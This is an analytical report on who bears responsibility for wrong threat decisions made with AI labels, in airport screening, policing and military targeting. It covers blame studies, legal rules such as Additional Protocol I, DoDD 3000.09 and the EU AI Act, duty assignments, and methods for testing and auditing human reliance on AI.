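Participants described the AI as a tool but still held it partly responsible. They gave it more credit than blame. After a crash, they rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active AI, but when the driver avoided a crash, they rated the two about equally responsible. If people judge security staff the same way, the AI will receive much of the credit for the weapons it helps catch, while the screener takes most of the blame for those that get through.

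Participants did not rate a device without AI as more responsible for a crash when it was active. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points, although this drop was not significant in the main statistical model. Drivers may therefore be held less responsible when using an active AI partly because they have a warning device of any kind. The researchers tested the device without AI in a separate follow-up, so the comparison is less secure than if they had assigned all 940 people at random.

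Other research appears to find the reverse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly. The story didn't indicate which member had caused it. People assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was another human. They did so even when they had to imagine being that human. The researchers' explanation is that people saw the AI as less autonomous, and so held its human partner more responsible.

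The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared an active AI with an inactive one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. An AI may relieve a person of some responsibility, but less than a human colleague would. A security manager who replaces the second of two human reviewers with software could therefore leave the remaining reviewer with more of the blame.

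The effect may not extend to every task. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no difference in felt responsibility or guilt between people who shared a decision with a machine and people who shared it with another human. Their participants made their own choices in a game about dividing money, rather than reading about someone else's.

How much the AI does also affects how much responsibility people assign to the human reviewer. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave each of 300 people one of three accounts of a flawed legal recommendation. Ratings of the reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.56 out of 7 when the AI only organised documents, 4.44 when it drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could examine and revise, and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis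 and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. The AI's average rating rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. Observers therefore do hold a reviewer with little influence less responsible when they are told plainly about the arrangement. The accounts varied the AI's tasks, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene all at once, so the study cannot show which of these mattered.

How much people blame someone also depends on who else they could blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found that when a story about an AI that hacked bank accounts included the developer, people saw the user as less of a cause, but did not see the AI as less of one. Studies that cover only the person and the AI may therefore exaggerate the person's part.

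### Explanations and blame after a wrong label

An explanation of the AI's label could make the person deciding more blameworthy, because it gives them a chance to notice that the label is wrong. Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, tested this with an app that labels mushrooms as edible or not. In the first study, 410 people classified mushrooms in 15 photographs with the app's help. About half also saw which parts of the image had influenced the label, and similar example images. Everyone then imagined giving a friend a mushroom that the app had recommended, and learned that it was poisonous.

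People who had seen explanations blamed the AI slightly less (3.72 out of 7, compared with 4.15). They did not blame themselves significantly more (5.53, compared with 5.34). A second study with 501 people tested three types of explanation separately and found no significant effect on either kind of blame. The reduction in the first study may have come from combining two explanations, or from chance.

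In the second study, people blamed themselves more if they believed they could have recognised the wrong label. How much they blamed the AI was uncorrelated with how much they blamed themselves, so they did not seem to divide a fixed amount of blame between the two. The causal shares of the person and the AI, by contrast, add up to a fixed total, so any part of the variation that does not come from the person comes from the AI.

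### Why causal share and blame come apart

Causal share describes a pattern over many cases, while blame usually concerns one. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events, the counterfactual pivotality model:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for the person's own choice to decide the outcome. If a strike needs an officer's approval and the officer gives it, N is 0 and the officer scores 1. An officer who approves every target still scores 1, despite having a causal share of 0, because the officer had no effect on which targets the military struck but could have stopped any one of the strikes. If either of two officers could have authorised the strike alone and both did, N is 1 and each scores 1/2, because one would have had to refuse for the other's choice to matter.

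People also judge whether someone broke a rule or neglected a duty. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) reports three studies with 628 participants and examples from driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed an agent for violating a norm, whether the agent was a human or a machine. A screener who waves a bag through without looking has broken a rule even if a careful look would have led to the same decision.

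A person with a formal duty can be blamed even when they could do little. PAVE's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises a study in which people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car for a crash, although they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. Whether such blame is fair and who should be legally responsible are separate questions.

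The blame people expect can also change what they decide. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, whereas they blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. If officers expect the same reaction, they have a personal reason to approve a target that the AI has labelled a threat, even when they doubt the label. Their causal share of the decision would then fall, even though neither the AI nor their ability to judge the target had changed.

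## Who answers for a wrong threat decision

People may blame an officer for a wrong strike when the officer does not deserve it. Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a harm only if the person had control over the act and either knew what it would lead to or had a fair chance to find out. A wrong threat decision has many contributors, and some of them may meet these conditions when the person who made the final decision does not.

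### Control and a fair chance to know

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, describes a commander who receives an AI's recommendation to strike a target at 2:47 a.m. An allied country supplied the model, and allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The display shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

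The commander has minimal control, because refusing would stop the strike. But useful control also includes being able to refuse for a reason, and a target with a number beside it gives the commander few reasons. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not at fault for it. A screener who waves a bag through without looking at the image doesn't know what is inside, but had a fair chance to find out. The commander at 2:47 has much less of a chance, but knows that they can't check the evidence, so by approving anyway they knowingly take a risk. Whether that risk is reasonable depends on the consequences of waiting.

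The confidence figure also gives different people different amounts of foresight. If 0.94 is calibrated, about 6 such recommendations in 100 are wrong, and the figure gives no clue which six. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong recommendation among n is:

1 − 0.94ⁿ

The chance that at least one recommendation is wrong is 46% for 10 recommendations and 95% for 50. The commander who approves one strike may have no way to foresee that it is wrong, but whoever decides that a unit will act on hundreds of such recommendations can be almost certain that some will be wrong.

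### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Such a machine changes its own rules as it processes data, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control what it does. Matthias thought it unjust to hold either responsible for the results.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Neither the programmers nor the commander who sent the weapon out chose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for wrongful deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

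According to *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020), the argument depends on three claims: the machine cannot bear responsibility, its independence deprives people of control or foresight, and people need both to be responsible. Most critics, including Köhler, accept the first claim for current machines but dispute the second.

The argument still applies when an officer makes the final decision but has only the AI's label to go on. The officer chose to act but had no fair chance to know that the target was harmless, and the engineers who built the AI never saw the target.

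### Blame that falls on the nearest operator

Organisations usually find someone to blame after a disaster. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the organisations behind it.

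One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean it had closed, and much of the early blame fell on them.

Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be responsible, while Elish worries that the wrong person will take the blame. Both can happen in the same case if nobody meets the conditions for responsibility and the organisation blames the operator anyway.

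Elish's cases show that this happens, but they are too few to show how often. The experiments on public blame suggest it is avoidable, since people held a reviewer less responsible when the account made clear how little the reviewer did. An operator near the failure can also deserve blame, such as a school guard who had a second camera view and did not look at it. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if they know what the operator could see and do.

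Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But Kahn also argues that a person can be responsible without having direct control. When a US Navy F/A-18 is catapulted off an aircraft carrier, its pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer is more reliable. Kahn says the pilot is still responsible.

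A pilot is responsible for an aircraft in the sense of being in charge of it. But if the computer failed during the launch and the pilot had followed the manual, it would be unfair to blame the pilot for the crash. Rules that make an officer "responsible" for an AI-assisted decision often leave unclear whether the word means in charge or at fault.

### Responsibility for choosing the tool

The most direct reply to the gap argument is that someone chose to use the machine. Köhler separates two meanings of the claim that nobody can foresee what an AI will do. The claim may mean that the AI's behaviour cannot be predicted at all, in which case sending it armed into battle is reckless, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. Or it may mean that the AI is reliable but not perfect, like every other tool that carries risk, in which case its users know there is a risk and must judge whether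 it is worth taking.

The Pentagon takes a similar position. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Kahn expects militaries to write rules that assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when ships run aground.

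This reply works well for commanders who know how often the tool fails, but less well if a vendor concealed the failures or nobody tested for them, because the commander then lacked a fair chance to know. In that case the vendor or the tester bears more responsibility, and the commander has to explain why the unit used a tool without asking for test results.

Köhler accepts that some harms will remain for which nobody is to blame. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, the harm was an accident, and accidents happen with ordinary tools too. This argument is convincing for a single rare error, but less so for a system that produces thousands of targets. At that scale, a small error rate makes wrong strikes a predictable result of using the system, and someone decided to accept that result.

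### Sharing responsibility without diluting it

Several people can each be fully responsible for one wrong decision. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all approve a strike, and each does so without checking the target. Because any of them could have stopped the strike, each scores 1 under the counterfactual pivotality model described earlier, for a total of 3.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm extends the idea of sharing to people and machines. In Nyholm's example, an adult and a child rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and supervises, so the adult is responsible. Nyholm argues that a person who supervises an AI is in the adult's position.

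Köhler also holds the human responsible, though for a different reason, so the disagreement has little effect on threat decisions. Two people who go for a walk together act jointly, unlike two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Köhler argues that a person supervising an AI does not act jointly with it, because current AI lacks the capacities this requires.

In these workflows, the most important sharing of responsibility is between people, but each person may assume that someone else did the checking. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, holds that targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander all share the duty to verify a target. But it notes that a legal review based on the same outdated entry would not have found the error. Sharing responsibility therefore protects people only when each participant has a separate task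 and, where possible, separate evidence.

### Treating the AI as an instrument

Köhler proposes treating an AI like a police dog. The dog acts by itself to some degree, and nobody can predict its every move, yet people know how to assign responsibility when it bites a bystander. The trainer must prepare the dog for the job, make it controllable and warn users about the risks. The handler must know those risks and protect bystanders. If either neglects these duties, that person answers for the bite. Köhler argues that makers and users of AI have more control than trainers and handlers do, so their duties should be stricter.

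The comparison with a dog suits an AI weapon better than an AI adviser. A dog does not tell its handler who is dangerous, whereas an AI that labels targets shapes what the officer believes before the officer acts. A faulty speed camera is a closer comparison. If the camera has a valid test certificate and its reading is plausible, a police officer who relies on the reading has done nothing wrong, but anyone who signed the certificate without testing the camera has. The camera comparison leads to Köhler's practical conclusion that people need defined duties before anyone uses the instrument.

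### The duty to verify a target in armed conflict

The law of armed conflict already imposes one such duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security describes this rule as binding custom. The rule applies only to attacks in armed conflict, so baggage screeners and school guards are accountable under other laws and their employers' rules.

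What is feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions at the moment of the attack. A crew with an incoming missile on its radar can do less than planners who have weeks to study a fixed building. Under Article 52, attackers who doubt whether a school or another normally civilian object is in military use must presume that it is not.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, applies it to decision-support systems in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements themselves and that relying only on one system's output is unlikely to be enough. It wants users to have time to deliberate, another source to check against and a practical way to reject the output. Its view is influential but does not bind states. If the ICRC is right, a commander who gives officers 20 seconds per target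 has already limited how much they can verify.

A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. Just Security argues that the Minab strike was unlawful on its face because the school was a civilian object. The US position is that a reasonable, good-faith mistake is lawful. Failing to check the building's current use would be a separate breach. To prove a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show intent and knowledge. According to Just Security, an outdated database entry falls well short of that standard.

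Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, takes a harder view in the institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Bo argues that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo finds the failures at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff did not at least accept the risk of hitting civilians. The two analyses differ partly over whether accepting a risk is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute's general rule is usually read more narrowly.

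Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them. Just Security says the commander must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but Article 28 sets that test for civilian superiors. Both tests require that a subordinate committed a crime, so an honest mistake by the staff would not make the commander guilty under this rule.

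Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would need to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, at least through negligence. They would not need to prove intent to hit a school. CNN reported that commanders bypassed warnings about old data. A general warning would not identify a particular building as a school, but it makes it harder for a commander to claim there was no reason to check.

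The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so it could not be brought against a civilian analyst or a vendor's engineer. The ICRC holds that parties to a conflict remain responsible for the effects of any system they use, so a government can be answerable to victims even when no individual is guilty. Customary law also requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

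### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets to an officer may therefore fall outside the policy, unless it is part of a weapon system. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would close much of this gap.

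The directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgement for weapons within its scope but does not define that level. It is more specific about the interface, which must be easy for trained operators to understand and give clear feedback on the system's status. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The military services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and commanders must use each system in line with its design and testing.

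The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, although the defence official quoted by NOTUS said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text allows weapons that select and engage targets themselves. Some of them, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, do not need the special senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

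The text may also have changed, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September. Anyone who relies on the January 2023 wording should check whether a newer version has replaced it. The memorandum also states that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but that sentence concerns civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance, and does not settle who answers for a wrong target.

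The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a central collection of failures and near misses, according to an Arms Control Association article. The House committee's version is less specific, and the article says it is uncertain whether the Senate provisions will get through Congress.

Allied forces word their standards differently. The Cove quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility". These standards rest on much the same law of armed conflict but imply different procedures, training and records. The differences matter when an officer uses a partner's software. In The Cove's scenario, the commander must spend part of the 90 seconds asking the legal officer whose standard applies.

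A reported understanding between the United States and China is vaguer still. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in talks that month that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, so nobody can tell whether human involvement means approving each strike, supervising a weapon or merely writing its instructions, and an auditor has no standard to apply. An earlier understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, from November 2024, did appear in writing, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

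### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not cover military targeting because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 14 requires the providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these rules aim to give the overseer control and a chance to know, so they come close to the two conditions for moral responsibility.

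A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person's face out of a crowd. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that travellers are who they claim to be.

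Suppose each reviewer correctly confirms 80% of true matches and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces wrong confirmations from 10% to 1%, but also reduces correct ones from 80% to 64%. The rule therefore protects innocent people but causes more wanted people to be missed. The requirement to review "separately" matters because if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, wrong confirmations stay at 10%.

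These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Airport baggage scanners come under separate aviation-security law, and the AI Act only requires EU lawmakers to take its standards into account when they write new technical rules for them.

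### Assigning duties before anyone uses the system

None of these rules specifies who must check the age of a database entry or recalculate an alarm's precision. An organisation has to assign these tasks itself, and should do so before an accident gives anyone a reason to shift blame. One person may hold several of the roles below. In an airport or a school, the "commander" is the manager who decides to use the system.

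| Role | Duty before use | Record that proves it | Error this person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | State what the AI can label and where it fails, and make the display show what it could not check | Dated specification and list of known failures for each version | A failure the developer knew of, or should have found, and did not disclose |
| Tester | Measure hit and false-alarm rates under realistic conditions, including harmless look-alikes | Test report with the mix of cases and the results for each condition | A misleading error rate caused by a poor test or an incomplete report |
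| Data owner | Date every entry, recheck it before it reaches a set age and resolve doubts about it | History of observations, checks and objections | A wrong label based on an outdated or disputed entry |
| Threshold setter | Set the threshold using the local base rate and the agreed cost of each error | Signed calculation of expected misses, false alarms and precision | Misses or false alarms that a proper calculation would have predicted |
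| Decider | Complete the training, confirm access to a second source and report any lack of time or information | Training record and written objections, followed by a log of each decision | Approving a label against visible evidence, or without making an available check |
| Commander | Decide which cases the system may be used for, what checks are compulsory, how much time they get and when use must stop | Signed order stating these limits | Using an unsuitable system, or giving deciders no real chance to check it |

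Bo's analysis shows why the data owner and the commander need separate rows. Military platforms can flag old data and prompt staff to verify it, but someone has to configure those functions and someone has to insist that staff follow the prompts. Bo argues that failing to configure the functions properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

The Cove proposes procedures that would create records while the system is in use. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identity and any doubts about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item by name. This would document that the commander heard a confidence figure such as "0.94", but not that the figure was right. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk. The legal officer would ask whether the evidence held up without the AI, and what the commander would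 ask if given ten more seconds. These procedures are drafts for units to try, and they come without test results.

Suppose software labels a parked truck "rocket launcher, 94%", and an officer approves a strike that kills three workers. The truck was a well-drilling rig whose folded mast resembled a launch rail.

Investigators begin with the developer's list of known failures, which includes vehicles with folded masts. The tester reported trying the AI on 100 launchers and 100 drilling rigs. It labelled 94 of the launchers and 6 of the rigs as launchers, so 94 of its 100 alarms were right. Both the developer and the tester fulfilled the duties the table lists for them.

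The district had about 10 launchers and 1,000 drilling rigs. At the tested rates, the AI would correctly flag about 9 launchers and wrongly flag 60 rigs, so only about 14% of its alarms would be right. The threshold setter's file doesn't contain this calculation, and the threshold setter answers for letting officers see "94%" without making it.

The data owner kept an up-to-date register of drilling permits, and the truck was in it. But the commander's order allowed officers to approve any label above 90% confidence without a second source, and it gave them no access to the register. The commander answers for that order. In the ICRC's view, the order was also unlikely to satisfy the duty to verify.

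The officer's log shows 90 seconds of review, a video of a stationary truck and a written request, made a month earlier, for access to the register. The officer made the final decision but had no fair chance to learn what the truck was. Investigators would still ask whether the officer could have waited. The truck was parked with no sign of a launch under way, so there may have been time for another look. If so, the officer answers for not taking it.

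If the register had been one click away and the officer had not opened it, the officer would also answer for that, but the commander and threshold setter would be no less responsible. If the tester had left the mix of cases out of the report, the tester would answer for the misleading 94%, but the threshold setter would still have to explain why nobody asked where the figure came from.

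## Training the deciders and testing them together with the AI

In the drilling-rig example, the tester carefully tested the AI but never tested the officers who would use it. The workflow's performance depends on the AI's accuracy and also on which wrong labels the deciders catch and which right ones they reject, so testing the AI alone is not enough to measure it.

GAO, the US government's audit office, found that TSA had rated the performance of airport body scanners without considering how well its officers resolved the items the scanners flagged. By June 2015, TSA could show that it was testing the next generation of scanners together with the officers.

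### A test with three arms

A joint test compares the AI alone, the person alone and both together on the same cases, all with known answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows why a tester needs all three arms. It used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
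|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel study, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. Without the AI-alone arm, the result would have looked like a success.

People remember cases, so nobody should judge the same one twice. Half of the deciders can judge set A alone and set B with the AI, while the other half do the reverse. The test with the AI should use the same display, time limit and rules for which cases a person sees as in real use. If people review only the cases that the AI flags, a threat that the AI clears counts as a miss for the pair.

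Such tests must be large when threats are rare. At a base rate of 1%, testers need 20,000 bags to include 200 threats. They usually add extra threats to a smaller set of bags instead, but people miss fewer threats when threats are common. The test can therefore overstate the hit rate in daily work, even when it compares the three arms fairly well.

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the part of a planned comparison in which people work alone. The 35 participants, mostly students, sorted ships on a simulated surveillance screen by counting suspicious features. Up to two features meant "friendly", three or four meant "uncertain", and five to seven meant "suspect". Each 12-minute scenario had 30 ships, whose features changed over time.

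Participants classified about 81% of the ships correctly. They recognised nearly all the friendly ships but only 60% to 75% of the suspect ones, depending on the scenario. When they misclassified a ship, they usually chose the less threatening class. They were right at least 90% of the time when they called a ship suspect.

The researchers plan to add an AI that learns from people's decisions. It may reduce random errors, but it could also copy their tendency to underrate threats. A simple program that counted the features would make no mistakes on this task, so the planned comparison should include an AI-alone arm.

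### When the pair beats the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The same team did another meta-analysis in October 2026, this time on generative AI, such as chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Both papers express differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

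| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results comparing the pair with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Results that also include the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, on average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 analysis also found that the pair outperformed both when the person was better than the AI (g = +0.46), and did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the hotel and bird results, but the analysis did not test it directly.

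The older analysis is in some ways the closer match for threat labels, because the 2026 analysis excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, which still do much of the labelling in security work. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so widely in both analyses that neither average predicts how a particular checkpoint or command post will perform.

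The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement. Airports divide the work this way when a detector looks for explosives and the screener also looks for guns and knives. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a test of this arrangement with 112 airport screeners. The detector caught 75% of explosives, and screeners working with it caught more than 90%. But when the detector marked a harmless item in a bag that also held a knife, screeners were more likely to miss the knife. Testing the detector alone could not have shown this, because it looked only for explosives.

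A fixed rule could also combine separate judgements from people and the AI, instead of one person weighing the AI's label. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of people and AI systems outperformed either alone across more than 2,100 written cases, because people and AI made different kinds of errors. A three-arm test already contains the AI's answers and people's unaided answers to the same cases, so testers can calculate, without another experiment, how a fixed rule such as double review would have performed.

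### Measures of reliance

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Pair's hit rate | Threats that the workflow calls threats ÷ all threats, including those the decider never saw |
| Pair's false-alarm rate | Harmless cases that the workflow calls threats ÷ all harmless cases |
| Acceptance of wrong labels | Wrong labels that the decider follows ÷ all wrong labels shown |
| Rejection of right labels | Right labels that the decider overrules ÷ all right labels shown |
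| Decision time | Time from the label's appearance to the decision, with separate medians for right and wrong labels |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | Decider's average stated confidence − share of decisions that are right |

Testers should report wrong "threat" labels separately from wrong "not a threat" labels, because a person may be good at dismissing false alarms and still overlook what the AI missed.

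If deciders record their own view before seeing the AI's label, testers can also tell whether they followed the AI or already agreed with it. Nguyen and colleagues did this, but they showed each participant only six wrong labels, so one person's score could change only in steps of 17 percentage points or more. That is precise enough to compare groups but too coarse to grade an individual.

The confidence gap shows whether people are too sure of themselves overall. In the maritime study, participants answered true-or-false questions about each scenario and rated their confidence. They got 57% to 67% right, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. As with the AI's own confidence, testers should also check that people's confidence is higher when the decision is right, even if the gap is zero.

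Decision time is hard to interpret by itself. The screeners who missed more knives took about as long as the others.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Asking staff how much they trust a system, as organisations often do, is a poor substitute for observing how they use it. In the CASRA test, screeners reported similar trust in all three conditions, but they followed wrong alarms much less often when there was a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag than when the bag was harmless.

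*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 military aviators on simulated flight tasks. Neither their general trust in technology nor their reported trust in the automation predicted how much they used it. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and use, but it doesn't support using a trust questionnaire in place of a behavioural test.

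*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes US Army researchers' first attempt to write a weapons questionnaire that reflected battlefield conditions. The researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop exercise to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. Some questions asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire.

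The researchers then used data from three of the events to examine which answers tended to go together, and found four groups. Three concerned how well the device worked and followed the plan, how dangerous it was, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because questions expressing trust counted negatively towards it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. They had also filmed soldiers using the systems and were still analysing the recordings. The project has therefore not yet shown whether soldiers trust these weapons too much or too little.

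### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, the share of labels that deciders reject, is easy to calculate from a log. But a low rate may mean either that the AI is accurate or that the deciders are not paying attention. The table shows three hypothetical workflows that each process 1,000 labels.

| Workflow | Wrong labels | Overrides | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels rejected | Wrong final decisions |
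|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, attentive decider | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor AI, inattentive decider | 200 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 230 |
| Poor AI, attentive decider | 200 | 250 | 180 | 70 | 90 |

The first two workflows both have an override rate of 5%, but the second produces more than 11 times as many wrong decisions. A manager who set a target of 5% would penalise the attentive decider in the third workflow, who prevents more than half of the poor AI's errors. A sudden change in the rate is still a useful warning, because it probably means that the AI, the cases or the people have changed. Someone should then check labels with known answers to find out which.

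### Auditing with seeded cases

Suppose auditors place 60 wrong "threat" labels among the normal cases in a simulator, and deciders accept six of them. The observed rate is 10%, but another 60 cases could have given a different count. A standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. The result is roughly 5% to 20%, so deciders may be accepting as few as one wrong label in 20 or as many as one in five. If they had accepted 60 out of 600, the interval would be about 8% to 13%.

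The formula treats the 60 cases as independent, which they may not be. If ten deciders saw six wrong labels each, the six acceptances could all come from one person who approves everything. Or six people could have made one mistake each, which would suggest a problem with the display or the time limit. Auditors need the results for each person to tell these apart.

The tests also need to include correct labels, because a decider who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test with only wrong ones. Suppose the same deciders accept 42 of 60 correct "threat" labels, or 70%. They are then seven times as likely to accept a correct "threat" label as a wrong one. In the running example, where 15.4% of "threat" labels are correct, about 56% of those they accept would be correct.

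Deciders who accept no wrong labels in a test may still accept some in use. If they accept 1% of wrong labels, the chance that they accept none in a test with 300 wrong labels is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfect score on that test is compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. The upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score is roughly 3 divided by the number of wrong labels tested, so auditors would need about 3,000 without an error to lower the limit to 0.1%. At an error rate of 1%, a targeting unit that reviewed 1,000 wrong labels a year would approve about ten of them.

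These limits apply only to the kinds of error that the auditors seeded. Testing officers on drilling rigs with folded masts doesn't show how they would handle an outdated database entry.

### Threat image projection

Airports have long inserted test cases into screeners' live work through threat image projection (TIP). The system adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar screens.

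Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has:

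new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

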